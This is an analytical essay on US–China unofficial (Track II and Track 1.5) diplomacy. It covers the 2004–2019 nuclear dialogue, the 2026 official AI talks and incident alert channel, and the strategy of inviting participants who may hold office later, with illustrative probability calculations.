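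Governments sometimes ask independent experts for advice and let them decide what it says. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned a series of scientific reports, and 29 nations nominated representatives to the advisory panel for the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The report says that more than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that the pace of AI progress "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

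Unofficial talks can take years to influence policy. At the 1964 Pugwash conference in India, the Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov was still arguing that his country should have missile defences, according to British Pugwash. Eight years later, after long involvement by Pugwash scientists, the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty limiting them. A funder who checked for results in 1965 would have found very little. But the Soviet scientists in those meetings could reach their leaders. Funders have much less reason to be as patient with a dialogue whose members can reach neither a government nor a company.

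## When does a Track II dialogue become Track 1.5, and what follows?

An organiser whose participants cannot reach a government can try to involve the government in the dialogue. This usually happens gradually. The organiser begins by briefing a ministry on the last meeting, and a few years later some of the ministry's staff are attending.

### Five steps closer to government

The table divides this drift into steps, each with a question for checking whether a dialogue has taken it.

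| Step | Test |
|---|---|
| Organisers brief governments | Does a ministry regularly get an account of the meeting that the public does not? |
| Governments suggest topics | Would the agenda have been different if nobody had consulted an official? |
| Officials observe | Does anyone in the room hold a government, military or ruling-party post? |
| Officials speak in a personal capacity | Could two officials from the same ministry disagree in front of the foreigners? |
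| Participants carry instructions | Would a participant have to consult a government before answering an unexpected proposal? |

Dialogues can skip steps or take them in a different order. For example, when the Biden administration used unofficial talks to float ideas about military contacts, some participants may have had something close to instructions even if no official was present.

The usual definition of Track 1.5 depends only on whether officials are present, so it misses most of these differences. Under this definition, a meeting becomes Track 1.5 if a junior officer sits silently in the back row, but remains Track II if a professor repeats a ministry's instructions, even though the government has more control over the second meeting. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, also warns that people in the field define the two terms differently.

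Even people who attended the same talks can disagree about when they became Track 1.5. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, write that the American–Chinese nuclear dialogue was "billed as a Track-1.5 activity" when it began in 2004. In *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020), a collection of essays by participants, the retired Chinese major general Yao Yunzhu says that the Beijing meetings moved up to Track 1.5 only in 2009.

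### The nuclear dialogue of 2004 to 2019

Among U.S.-China dialogues, the nuclear dialogue is the best-documented case of this drift. It grew out of an informal round table in Beijing in 2002. Several participants then lobbied Washington for regular talks. Donald Rumsfeld, President Bush's defense secretary, wanted the two militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency agreed to fund the talks.

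Roberts counts 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii, and puts the agency's total spending at about $5 million. That is roughly $230,000 a meeting, within the range that Founders Pledge gives for a typical session.

The US and Chinese governments were both involved early on. Think tanks, chiefly Pacific Forum, ran the American side, but they consulted officials beforehand about timing, content and the messages the US government wanted to send. The two main Chinese partners were research bodies affiliated with the military and the foreign ministry.

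The first Beijing meeting had 29 participants, who presented formal papers and then took questions. After 2009 there were more than 80 participants. According to Yao, the Chinese team came to include serving and retired officers, arms control ambassadors, commerce officials and weapons scientists. The Americans sent retired four-star commanders and senior officials from the defense, state and energy departments.

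The Second Artillery, which operated China's nuclear missiles and later became the Rocket Force, went through several of the steps in the table. It sent nobody to the earliest meetings. In the late 2000s its representatives began attending, but they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they sat at the conference table and presented papers on strategy and operations. Santoro and Gromoll recall that the first representatives were retired and that active-duty officers came later.

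The decline was quicker. China postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting, citing new American sanctions on a military procurement department and its head. Yao adds that Chinese participants had trouble getting visas and that several were harassed at American airports. According to Santoro, the seniority and quality of the Chinese delegation fell sharply from 2018, and no Rocket Force officers came to Hawaii in 2019.

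The Pentagon agency gave the Chinese side until March 2020 to reschedule a missed meeting in Beijing, and ended the programme when the Chinese did not. This is probably why Roberts dates the end to 2019 and Yao dates it to March 2020.

### What each side learned

Santoro and Gromoll estimate that participants needed three to five years to trust each other enough to go beyond prepared positions, and about as long to agree on basic terms. For example, the Chinese participants associated "deterrence" with blackmail, so they were alarmed when Americans talked about strengthening it.

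From the late 2000s, Chinese delegates sometimes disagreed with each other in front of the Americans. In 2008 the Americans heard about a high-level review of China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Party leaders had decided to deal with any weakness in the policy by improving China's weapons before adding many more.

Officers joined the dialogue in the same years, so their presence evidently did not stop people from talking. It may not have encouraged them either, since many participants had already been meeting for years.

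The Chinese wanted the United States to accept "mutual vulnerability", meaning that each country could survive the other's first strike and hit back. Some very senior American delegates readily agreed that this was an "objective fact", but explained that no president could say so publicly because Congress and allies such as Japan would object. An official delegation would have found it much harder to admit that the two countries were mutually vulnerable.

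The Americans also learned why one of their reassurances was failing. The United States kept telling China that US missile defences were not meant to stop the kind of large attack China could launch. But Chinese planners assumed that an enemy would strike first and that China would retaliate with whatever missiles survived. If only five survived, a defence built to stop five North Korean missiles might stop them too.

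Some exchanges backfired. When the Americans warned that basing nuclear and conventional missiles together was dangerous, they were told that their concern made China more confident in its decision to do so.

Roberts concedes that American policy did not change in response to what the participants had learned, even about missile defence. Serving American officials had taken part regularly, which gave the government direct access to Chinese thinking but did not guarantee that it would act on what it heard.

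### Why there were no official nuclear talks

Santoro and Gromoll describe official talks as Washington's main objective. Presidents Bush and Hu agreed to hold them in 2006, but the two defence ministries held only one seminar, at the Pentagon in April 2008. They postponed the next one after the United States approved an arms sale to Taiwan. In 2010 the Obama administration offered to brief China on its new nuclear strategy, but only in an official meeting. China declined, probably because it could get the information elsewhere.

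Chinese participants said that official talks would put pressure on China to reveal the size of its forces and make US-China relations resemble those between the United States and the Soviet Union. Later they added that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were working so well. The Americans replied that Track 1.5 could not replace Track I, and that they might stop paying for the unofficial talks.

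Many Chinese participants disagreed with their government. After Presidents Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands in California in 2013, these participants told the Americans they would recommend official talks. The Communist Party rejected what Roberts describes as the "apparently unanimous advice" of its experts, one of whom said Beijing "was not listening to us".

The unofficial dialogue could have made it easier for Beijing to refuse official talks by giving it much of what it would have got from them. Suppose that understanding American nuclear policy is worth 10 to Beijing, in arbitrary units, and that the pressure to disclose in official talks is a disadvantage of 6. With no other source of information, Beijing gains 4 by agreeing to official talks. If an unofficial dialogue already supplies 7 of the 10, official talks add only 3, which is less than the disadvantage of 6, so Beijing refuses.

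On those figures, ending the dialogue should have brought China to official talks. The two governments held a round on arms control in November 2023, more than three years after the dialogue ended, but China suspended the talks the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan. China had also been reluctant to begin the official nuclear dialogue that the two presidents agreed on in 1997, seven years before the unofficial one started. Beijing probably thought the drawbacks of official talks outweighed the benefits, whether or not Track 1.5 existed. The evidence from after 2020 is weak, though, because relations were deteriorating for many other reasons.

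### What the participants concluded

The published assessments come from participants, several of whom also helped organise the meetings. Santoro and Gromoll call the dialogue "win-win". They accept that the Americans revealed more, but point out that much of what they said was already public in the United States, whereas what the Chinese said was hard to find elsewhere. Roberts, who held a senior Pentagon post from 2009 to 2013, thinks the dialogue exceeded expectations and ended at an especially bad time. He lists the failure to start official talks among its disappointments.

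Yao also considers the dialogue a success and blames its decline on the Trump administration's approach to China. She agrees that official talks are necessary. But when participants from both countries met online in September 2020 to review the dialogue, the Chinese side worried that an unrealistic American hope for official talks had hindered unofficial talks that were useful in themselves.

Li Bin, a Tsinghua professor who once ran the arms control division of a Chinese weapons research institute, says that official talks can deal with policy, Track II is more flexible for brainstorming, and Track 1.5 can combine the benefits of both. As an example of what China and the United States had lost, Li cites the 2020 American invitation for China to join talks with Russia on the New START treaty. The treaty's rules for counting weapons could not apply to China's forces, and experts could have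 discussed alternatives before Washington issued the invitation.

By 2022 Santoro had become less hopeful. He wrote that nobody could tell whether the dialogues had brought official talks any closer, and that reviving them would be "almost pointless" unless both sides treated official talks as an urgent goal. He noted that American and Russian experts had known each other for decades but had neither prevented nor limited the collapse in relations between their countries.

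Santoro's standard is too strict. By his own account, the dialogue gave Washington rare information about Chinese nuclear thinking, which was useful with or without official talks. But the Americans had reason to worry that Beijing would settle for Track 1.5 permanently, and including more senior people did not prevent that.

### Kraft's autonomy dilemma

Organisers who move closer to government also risk losing their independence. Herman Kraft, a political scientist at the University of the Philippines, examined this problem in *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track Two Diplomacy in Southeast Asia* (2000). He wrote about regional networks of security institutes. Many of the institutes had close ties to their governments, and officials often attended the networks' meetings in a personal capacity.

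Those ties gave the institutes influence. Their proposals contributed to the creation of the ASEAN Regional Forum, an official security forum that first met in 1994. But an institute that depends on a minister's goodwill finds it harder to criticise the minister's policy or raise a subject the government wants to avoid. An institute that stays independent can speak freely, but officials may stop listening to it.

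Closeness to officials does not always bring influence. The Chinese nuclear experts sat beside serving officers and worked with institutes tied to the state, but the party still ignored their advice on official talks. Scholars who never meet an official may still lack independence, since they may depend on the state for a job or permission to travel.

The trade-off is also less rigid than the word "dilemma" implies. In the 1990s the Southeast Asian institutes began holding a regional colloquium on human rights, which several of their governments disliked as a subject. A participant who never criticises the government may also just agree with it, in which case more distance from the government would change nothing.

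A weaker version of Kraft's argument still holds despite these objections. Closeness to officials makes criticism riskier and gives a proposal a better chance of reaching them, though it guarantees neither silence nor influence. It is hard to measure how much criticism people withhold, because there is usually no record of the questions they decided not to ask.

### The official AI talks

American and Chinese officials have held direct talks on AI, though with a long gap. The first took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs, the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, and the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected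 to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no project.

The talks resumed only after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other".

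On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue held under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

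Xi made a state visit to the United States later that week. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the governments agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

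The two governments gave the dialogue different names. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement about a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump prefers "Super Intelligence" to "AI", which the Chinese text uses throughout. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for far more capable systems, so an engineer could reasonably ask whether an "SI incident" includes a failure of an ordinary model.

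On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the question to "the competent department", according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. In November, Bessent said the two sides were still setting up the direct channel, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026).

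As of 17 November, the next round was still due that month. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### What is left for unofficial talks?

Now that officials can speak to each other directly, they have less reason to attend unofficial meetings. An official with a question about incident alerts can raise it in the official dialogue and get an answer with some authority. If officials stay away, participants in unofficial talks may speak more freely, but they will have to work harder to get governments to listen.

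The change of ministries makes that more difficult. In 2024, a former diplomat with friends at the State Department or the Chinese foreign ministry knew people close to the talks. In September 2026, the Treasury and China's trade negotiators were handling the talks, and a retired general's best contacts may work for neither.

But governments could also want unofficial talks to move closer to official ones, because they have agreed to build a system without settling how it will work. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the commentary account 玉渊谭天, suggested that the November round should define serious risks and decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. Its author had spoken to leading participants in Track II talks and to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. Bessent gave his November update in a speech to members of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations,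 which runs unofficial dialogues. Official and unofficial circles clearly overlap, but neither example shows a government directing an unofficial dialogue.

Experts could help with the definitions without seeing any secrets. An American team and a Chinese team could separately review the same 100 published AI failures and mark the ones that deserve a warning to the other country. If the Americans marked 30 and the Chinese 20, with only 10 on both lists, they would have 30 disputed cases to discuss. Negotiators would then know where a simple promise to report "serious incidents" was likely to fail. At Brookings in October, Kyle Chan similarly proposed starting with limited exchanges, including discussions of public information, according to China Daily.

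An exercise like that could easily begin to shift a dialogue towards Track 1.5. Officials who found the results useful might suggest the next set of cases, send someone to watch, and eventually tell participants which definition to defend.

### Benefits and risks of moving closer

Supporters of closer ties expect ideas to reach government faster and with fewer mistakes. Roberts says the nuclear dialogue helped newly appointed officials learn the subject quickly. That would be valuable in AI, where the technology changes between meetings. Lewis Dunn, a former American arms control official, suggests in the same collection that Track 1.5 explore subjects not ready for official talks and pass on the results. Official negotiators could then confirm any assurances and work out the details. This works only if official talks continue, and they did not after Geneva.

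Closer ties could also restrict the agenda. Washington kept chip controls out of the September talks, but China had complained in Geneva about American restrictions and may care about them more than any other topic. An independent dialogue can discuss whether the controls make Chinese developers less willing to share safety information. If American officials help to choose the topics, they may well leave that question out.

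Governments also lose some deniability. They can disown a professor's proposal more easily than one that a Treasury official supported over two days of meetings. Participants may become unsure who is speaking for whom, for example when a government asks one of them to float an idea.

Unofficial participants can weaken their own country's negotiators too. Suppose American officials want each country to report a serious AI incident within 24 hours, and a former official tells Chinese experts that Washington would probably accept 72. The Chinese negotiators then have a reason to hold out for 72, even if the former official was guessing. The damage is greater when serving officials attend the unofficial meeting, because their silence can look like agreement. Briefing participants on the official position would reduce this risk, but it would also tie the dialogue more closely to government.

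Once officials attend regularly, people also read meaning into their absence. The absence of Rocket Force officers in 2019 worried the Americans, who could not tell whether the cause was a protest, sanctions or trouble at the border. The US government threatened to end the dialogue unless China agreed to official talks.

The Pentagon could carry out that threat because it paid for the meetings. Academics from the two countries still met in Beijing in autumn 2019, in what Santoro and Gromoll class as Track II. The Brookings–Tsinghua AI dialogue has private funders, so the American government could not end it by withdrawing a grant, though Beijing could still stop its citizens from attending.

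## Is it worth inviting people who may hold power later?

An organiser who wants governments to listen, but would rather keep officials out of the room, can invite people before they take office. A "future influential" is a participant whom the organiser invites partly because they may hold power later. For example, a young think-tank researcher can speak freely this year and may be drafting the American position on AI incidents in five years. The drawback is that most researchers never get such a job, and nobody knows which ones will.

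Some organisers recruit by generation. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), for instance, published a set of reflections just before the presidents' summit that May. Most series mix people of different ages, and their organisers don't say who they expect to hold power later.

### Kelman's negotiators

According to a summary of Herbert Kelman's work quoted by Founders Pledge, one purpose of unofficial talks is to develop "cadres of people who may take part in future official negotiations".

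His best evidence, in the 2010 article by Wessells and colleagues, comes from a group of influential Israelis and Palestinians that he and Nadim Rouhana brought together in 1990. The members agreed to meet three times over the following year. They spent much of the first two meetings repairing trust that the Gulf crisis and war had damaged. At the third, in August 1991, they began to work out joint approaches to the hardest issues and decided to continue.

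Official Arab–Israeli negotiations opened in Madrid that autumn, and four of the group's six Palestinian members joined the negotiating team. A year later the Labor Party took power in Israel and gave several of the Israeli members high positions, though Kelman doesn't say how many. He also says that "many" participants from his workshops over the years took part in the discussions leading to Oslo, but gives no number.

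Four of the six Palestinians from Kelman's workshops joined the official talks in Madrid and Washington, which is a remarkable result but partly luck. Those talks excluded the Palestine Liberation Organization, so the Palestinian delegation consisted of people from civil society, mostly residents of the occupied territories, whom a university workshop could easily invite. If the PLO had been free to send its own officials, fewer of the six would probably have had seats. The four also did not join the separate channel that produced the Oslo agreement, so their appointments are better evidence that Kelman chose participants well than that his workshops produced the agreement.

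The appointments also disrupted the group. Several members left when they took official posts, and Kelman had to replace them. Others stayed and now had two roles, and the group spent much of its summer sessions in 1992 and 1993 discussing whether this was an advantage. An organiser who picks future officials will probably have to replace some of them too.

The Israeli-Palestinian peace process collapsed into violence even though former participants in unofficial talks held office. Çuhadar and Dayton, in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, asked practitioners to reflect on their unofficial work after the collapse. Kelman thought a lack of preparatory talks was a major reason the Camp David summit failed in 2000. Having Israelis and Palestinians who knew how to talk to each other was evidently not enough, at least when their leaders went into a summit unprepared.

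### Kaye's network of elites

An organiser can also aim to educate a whole community, without guessing which of its members will later hold power. In *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (2005), the political scientist Dalia Dassa Kaye compared security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia and described a process in three stages. Outside experts first teach a small, well-connected group about ideas such as arms control. The group then adapts the ideas to its own region and finally brings them into official policy. Few of the dialogues reached the last stage.

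The first stage helped spread knowledge of arms control. Before the 1990s, few people in either region knew its basic concepts. By 2005, partly because of the dialogues, both regions had large communities of people who did. A government that needed someone who understood treaty verification now had people to choose from. According to Founders Pledge, Kaye considered the main effect of the Middle East dialogues to be "a vast network of influential policy elites" who were more open to cooperation.

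Building a network is safer than relying on a few promising individuals, because its members can advise whoever gets the job. But Kaye wrote that participants took government posts only "occasionally", and she called the network's effect beyond them debatable.

The lessons participants draw could also make cooperation less likely. One Israeli told Kaye that meeting a Syrian had convinced him the gap between the two sides was unbridgeable. By contrast, an Israeli academic who met Iranians came to think their fear of an Israeli attack was genuine. An organiser cannot know which of the two will later advise a minister.

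Kaye did not think that participants had to like each other. She argued that France began to cooperate with Germany after the Second World War because it served French interests, and that warmer feelings came decades later. A future official could therefore leave a dialogue as suspicious as before and still have learned where cooperation would serve their country's interests.

### Kissinger in Prague

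Henry Kissinger is the most famous example of a participant who later gained power. He attended several Pugwash conferences in the 1960s, including one in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, in September 1964. He was then a well-known 41-year-old academic who already advised the State and Defense Departments, according to Radio Prague's *Shared destinies*.

A young Czech reporter, Jiří Dienstbier, interviewed Kissinger there about Germany's borders and nuclear disarmament. Dienstbier became a dissident after the Soviet-led invasion of 1968, and then the first foreign minister of post-communist Czechoslovakia. Hardly anyone would have guessed that the reporter would hold office, though any organiser could have seen that Kissinger might.

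Kissinger's biographer Niall Ferguson claims that Pugwash shaped Kissinger's policy on China. According to Founders Pledge's summary, Kissinger noticed in 1966 that Soviet attitudes to China were souring, and his Pugwash contacts then led to an invitation to Prague. There, in January 1967, he met Antonín Šnejdárek, who had links to both Pugwash and Czech intelligence. Šnejdárek asked whether the United States was planning an alliance with China against the Soviet Union. The question astonished Kissinger, and Ferguson believes the later opening to China grew out of it, according to Fang (2018), in *Understanding Kissinger*. Two years after the meeting, Kissinger was President Nixon's national security adviser, and in 1971 he flew secretly to Beijing.

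If Ferguson is right, a professor heard something valuable at an unofficial meeting and later used it in office. But Nixon did not need Kissinger to give him the idea. In 1967 Nixon wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that American policy in Asia had to "come urgently to grips with the reality of China", according to the Institute of Current World Affairs' *The ping heard round the world*. Kissinger may even have resisted the idea. The historian Stephen Sestanovich, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Only Nixon Could Go to China*, writes that Kissinger called Nixon's strategy a "flight of fancy" after first hearing it. If so, Šnejdárek's question had had little effect on him after two years.

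Winston Lord, who worked for Kissinger, said in ADST's oral history *Nixon Goes to China* (2013) that Nixon and Kissinger had reached the same conclusion independently, Kissinger mainly because of the Soviet Union. Lord's account is compatible with Ferguson's, since the conversation in Prague was also about the Soviet Union, but it could be true even if Pugwash had no influence.

Events also created the opportunity. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, China began looking for a counterweight to Moscow, according to Time's *The China Connection*, which draws on Kissinger's memoirs. His account needs to be treated with care, because the historian Nancy Bernkopf Tucker describes how he and Nixon cultivated a myth of a bold initiative that came out of nowhere.

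Founders Pledge does not credit Pugwash with the opening to China either. It suggests that Kissinger could have got the idea from studying the European balance of power, or that any national security adviser at the time would have seen the opportunity. The historian Alison Kraft (2018) thinks Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. Kissinger's years at Pugwash fit the first, weaker claim. He met people from the other side and heard what worried them, which probably helped him later as national security adviser, but nobody can trace a decision to it.

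### Between the AI dialogues and government

In the American–Chinese AI dialogues, most of the confirmed career moves are out of government. Colin Kahl attended the tenth Brookings–Tsinghua round, in Bali, after leaving the Pentagon (CISS, 2024). Rick Waters, a former State Department official who now directs Carnegie's China centre, co-chaired a separate online dialogue with Tsinghua in April 2025 (CISS, 2025). Former officials Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman have taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua series for years.

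Experience in office can help former officials judge what an official announcement means. On the Brookings podcast in July 2026, Hass reasoned that Trump and Xi knew they would meet again in September, so they would not have announced an AI dialogue in May unless they expected some progress by then. The September agreement on a regular dialogue supported his reading. An organiser who invites former officials like Hass may also be inviting people who will return to office.

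People who attended first and entered government afterwards are harder to find. Tarun Chhabra is a plausible but unconfirmed example. He directed a project on international order at Brookings, worked at a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and then coordinated American technology competition with China at the White House from 2021 to 2025, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra* (2026). The commission's biography lists no American–Chinese AI dialogue, and working at Brookings is not evidence of attending one.

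Tsinghua's published accounts of the early rounds do little to settle such questions. CISS's *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (2020) names Fu Ying and John Allen as the leaders of two teams of scholars. For the fifth round, in October 2021, CISS again names the leaders and adds that more than 20 team members took part. Public records do not appear to confirm that any American attended one of these dialogues and then joined the government. There may well be some who did, since the confidentiality that protects participants also hides what they did later.

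Even if Chhabra's attendance were confirmed, it would be weak evidence. He had already been a speechwriter for the secretary of defense and a director on President Obama's National Security Council, according to the Institute for China-America Studies' *Tarun Chhabra, Senior Director for Technology and National Security, NSC*. With that record, he was likely to return to government whether or not he attended a weekend of talks with Chinese experts.

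An organiser who counts only government jobs will miss some of the people with influence over AI, because some important posts are in industry. Chris Meserole said in January 2025 that he had taken part in about 11 of the Brookings–Tsinghua conversations. By then, according to Brookings, he was running the Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading AI developers set up to work on safety. Chhabra now heads national security policy at the AI company Anthropic.

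### What are the odds?

Suppose, for illustration, that a delegation has 12 members and each has a 5% chance of holding a relevant post within five years. If their careers are independent, the chance that none of them gets one is 0.95^12, or about 54%, so the chance that at least one does is about 46%.

The other country's delegation also has 12 members with the same prospects. If the two delegations' chances are independent, the chance that both have at least one member in a relevant post is 0.46 × 0.46, or about 21%. Those two people might not hold office at the same time, so the chance that they could telephone each other as officials is lower.

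A funder might pay $200,000 a session for two sessions a year, or $2 million over the five years. That would be a lot to spend on a one-in-five chance if the dialogue did nothing else. Participants' possible future influence makes more sense as an extra benefit. If two researchers would contribute equally to this year's discussion, the organiser loses nothing by choosing the one more likely to hold office.

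Choosing members well greatly improves the odds. If each member has a 10% chance of getting a post, the chance that at least one member from a given side gets a post rises to 72%, and the chance that this happens on both sides rises to 51%. Kelman did far better, as at least four of his six Palestinian members joined the negotiating team. If each had had a 5% chance of joining, the probability of that result would have been less than one in 10,000. He had picked people who were already prominent, and the negotiations then needed such people.

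### When an election moves everyone at once

American members' chances of getting a post are correlated, because a new president replaces thousands of political appointees. Suppose that all 12 American members are close to one party, which has an even chance of winning the next election. Each has a 10% chance of a post if that party wins and none if it loses, so each member's overall chance is still 5%. The table compares this delegation with one that has six members from each party.

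| American delegation | Chance that at least one member gets a post if Party A wins | If Party B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve members close to Party A | 72% | 0% | 36% |
| Six members close to each party | 47% | 47% | 47% |

A delegation drawn from one party will probably have at least one member in office if that party wins, and may have several, but it will have none if the party loses. A mixed delegation has the same chance of having a member in office whichever party wins.

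Founders Pledge argues for inviting people from both parties. It imagines a dialogue that makes good progress until the president loses an election to someone with no interest in talking to rivals. The unofficial talks continue, perhaps with the outgoing appointees as new members, and four years later a friendlier administration can resume the dialogue without starting from nothing.

Founders Pledge thinks some dialogues lean slightly liberal and recommends including more people from the right. It also notes that Republican presidents have found it much easier to get treaties through the Senate, reportedly because Democratic senators tend to support arms control whoever proposes it. A Republican who understands Chinese views on AI might therefore be especially useful if the United States and China negotiate a treaty. Having friends in each administration would also make the government less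 likely to restrict the dialogues.

Recent events support the case for delegations that include people from both parties. A Republican president agreed to restart the official AI talks in 2026, but the best-known former officials in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had served under Democratic presidents.

Inviting both Democrats and Republicans could make the discussion less open. A Democrat who admits to Chinese experts that an American policy has failed may worry that a Republican in the room will repeat the admission in the next campaign. An organiser can reduce this risk by choosing people who already trust each other, though such people may be hard to find.

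Both governments might also promote people with experience of the other country only when relations are good. Former participants from the two sides would then hold office at the same time more often, but in the years when officials can most easily talk to each other anyway.

### Chinese careers

A Chinese professor is less likely than an American one to leave a university for a senior government post. Most senior Chinese officials have spent their careers in the party, the ministries or the military. One exception is Wang Huning, who taught politics at Fudan University before joining the party's policy research office and eventually its top leadership. A Chinese scholar in an AI dialogue is more likely to gain influence as an adviser, as Xue Lan has done.

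If each of 12 Chinese members has only a 2% chance of getting a relevant post, the chance that at least one does is about 22%. With the American chance still at 46%, the chance that both sides have a member in such a post falls to about 10%. Counting advisory appointments would raise the Chinese figure, perhaps by a lot.

An organiser looking for a future vice minister would do better to invite someone who already works in a ministry. That would make the meeting Track 1.5, however, so in China an organiser may have to accept a less candid discussion to gain access later.

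Foreign organisers may also have little say in who comes. Between 1957 and 1964, senior Communist Party officials helped choose the scientists China sent to Pugwash, according to *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences*. They also shaped the scientists' message and set their objectives, which included winning over sympathetic foreigners. The party's methods have probably changed since then. If it still approves delegates, a young Chinese participant may be there because the party trusts them to deal with foreigners, which would be a good sign for their later career. But the party may instead have sent someone junior because it considered the meeting unimportant.

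Foreign recognition is a poor guide to whether a Chinese scholar will get an official post at home. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua belongs to the Munich Security Conference's young leaders programme and has held visiting positions at Yale and at a dialogue organisation, according to China Focus' *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao*. These roles reflect what organisers abroad think of Sun, but the Communist Party decides who gets official posts.

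### Would they have learned it anyway?

Organisers naturally invite people who already look likely to succeed. A participant who later takes office would probably have got the job anyway, though the organiser may be tempted to claim some credit. This is a good reason to doubt that dialogues advance anyone's career, but a weaker reason not to invite such people, since the purpose is for the eventual official to understand the other side.

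The people most likely to gain power, though, have the most opportunities to learn elsewhere. A former White House official already knows Chinese diplomats and would get intelligence briefings after returning to government. A technical researcher is less likely to hold office but may learn much more from the meeting. If the former official has a 20% chance of a post and the researcher 5%, the researcher would have to learn four times as much to be an equally good choice.

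People who understand both AI governance and American–Chinese relations are especially scarce in Western governments, according to Founders Pledge. A researcher who has spent several years in a dialogue would know things that few other candidates for a government post do. Inviting people who may hold power later probably helps most by easing this shortage.

### Old lessons and new risks

What participants learn can become outdated before they get to use it. Kelman's Palestinian members became negotiators within months of their third meeting, but somebody who attended the first Brookings–Tsinghua round in October 2019 and took office in January 2025 would have waited more than five years. Meserole recalled in the Brookings discussion that people were still absorbing the success of AlphaGo, a system that beat the best human players at the board game Go, when the organisers were planning the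 dialogue. An official who relied on what experts knew about AI then would badly underestimate today's systems.

Knowledge of people and how they think lasts longer. A former participant may still remember that Chinese experts use a term differently, or know which professor can explain a puzzling statement from Beijing. Rouhana found that Israelis and Palestinians "unlearned" things between meetings, which suggests that even this knowledge needs refreshing. Hass told the Brookings podcast that progress in the dialogue had been "very jagged" and that some meetings had seemed to achieve nothing, so someone who attends only once might see just one of those.

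Organisers can keep a group up to date by adding newcomers to a continuing project. Dong Ting of Tsinghua joined the dialogue in September 2023 through the working group on AI terms, four years after the series began. A specific task gives a younger person a reason to be there besides the power they may hold later, and lets older members see the quality of that person's work.

Attending can also damage the career prospects that made a person worth inviting, for instance by complicating a security clearance or confirmation hearing. If attendance cuts each member's chance of getting a post from 5% to 4%, the chance that at least one of the 12 gets a post falls from 46% to 39%. The most ambitious people may also decline because they have more to lose.

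Founders Pledge advises organisers to make clear that their talks are unofficial and to keep their home governments informed. This would give participants some protection if anyone later questioned their motives. The risk may also shrink as meetings become ordinary. In the article by Wessells and colleagues, Kelman recalled that the early Israeli–Palestinian meetings carried political risks, and sometimes legal or physical ones. Once the meetings were almost routine, most participants no longer minded if people knew they had attended.

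Kelman also worried about participants becoming too friendly, because people who seemed close to the other side could lose influence at home. He wanted the two sides to form an "uneasy coalition", whose members would trust each other because they believed the other side had its own reasons for wanting peace. They would not have to defend a friendship when they sought office.

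## How should an organiser combine the three groups?

A delegation can include both someone who speaks freely and someone the government listens to. For instance, a computer scientist might suggest that the two countries exchange the results of failed safety tests, and a ministry adviser might later put the suggestion in a memo. But the organiser has to consider whether the computer scientist would make that suggestion in front of the adviser.

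### A worked example

Suppose each participant has some chance of voicing a new idea at the meeting and some chance of getting an idea heard at home. The figures are invented.

| Participant | Voices the idea | Gets an idea heard at home | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Serving adviser | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Retired official | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An organiser with room for only one of them should choose the retired official. If there is room for two, the expert can voice the idea and the adviser can report it back to government. This gives 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, nearly three times the retired official's figure, but it assumes that the adviser is willing to pass on somebody else's idea.

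It also assumes that the expert speaks as freely as before. If the adviser's presence halves the expert's chance of voicing the idea, the result falls to 0.36. Pairing the expert with the retired official would then be better, at 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40, as long as the expert doesn't mind speaking in front of someone who has left government. The adviser is the better partner only if the expert's chance of voicing the idea stays above about 0.44.

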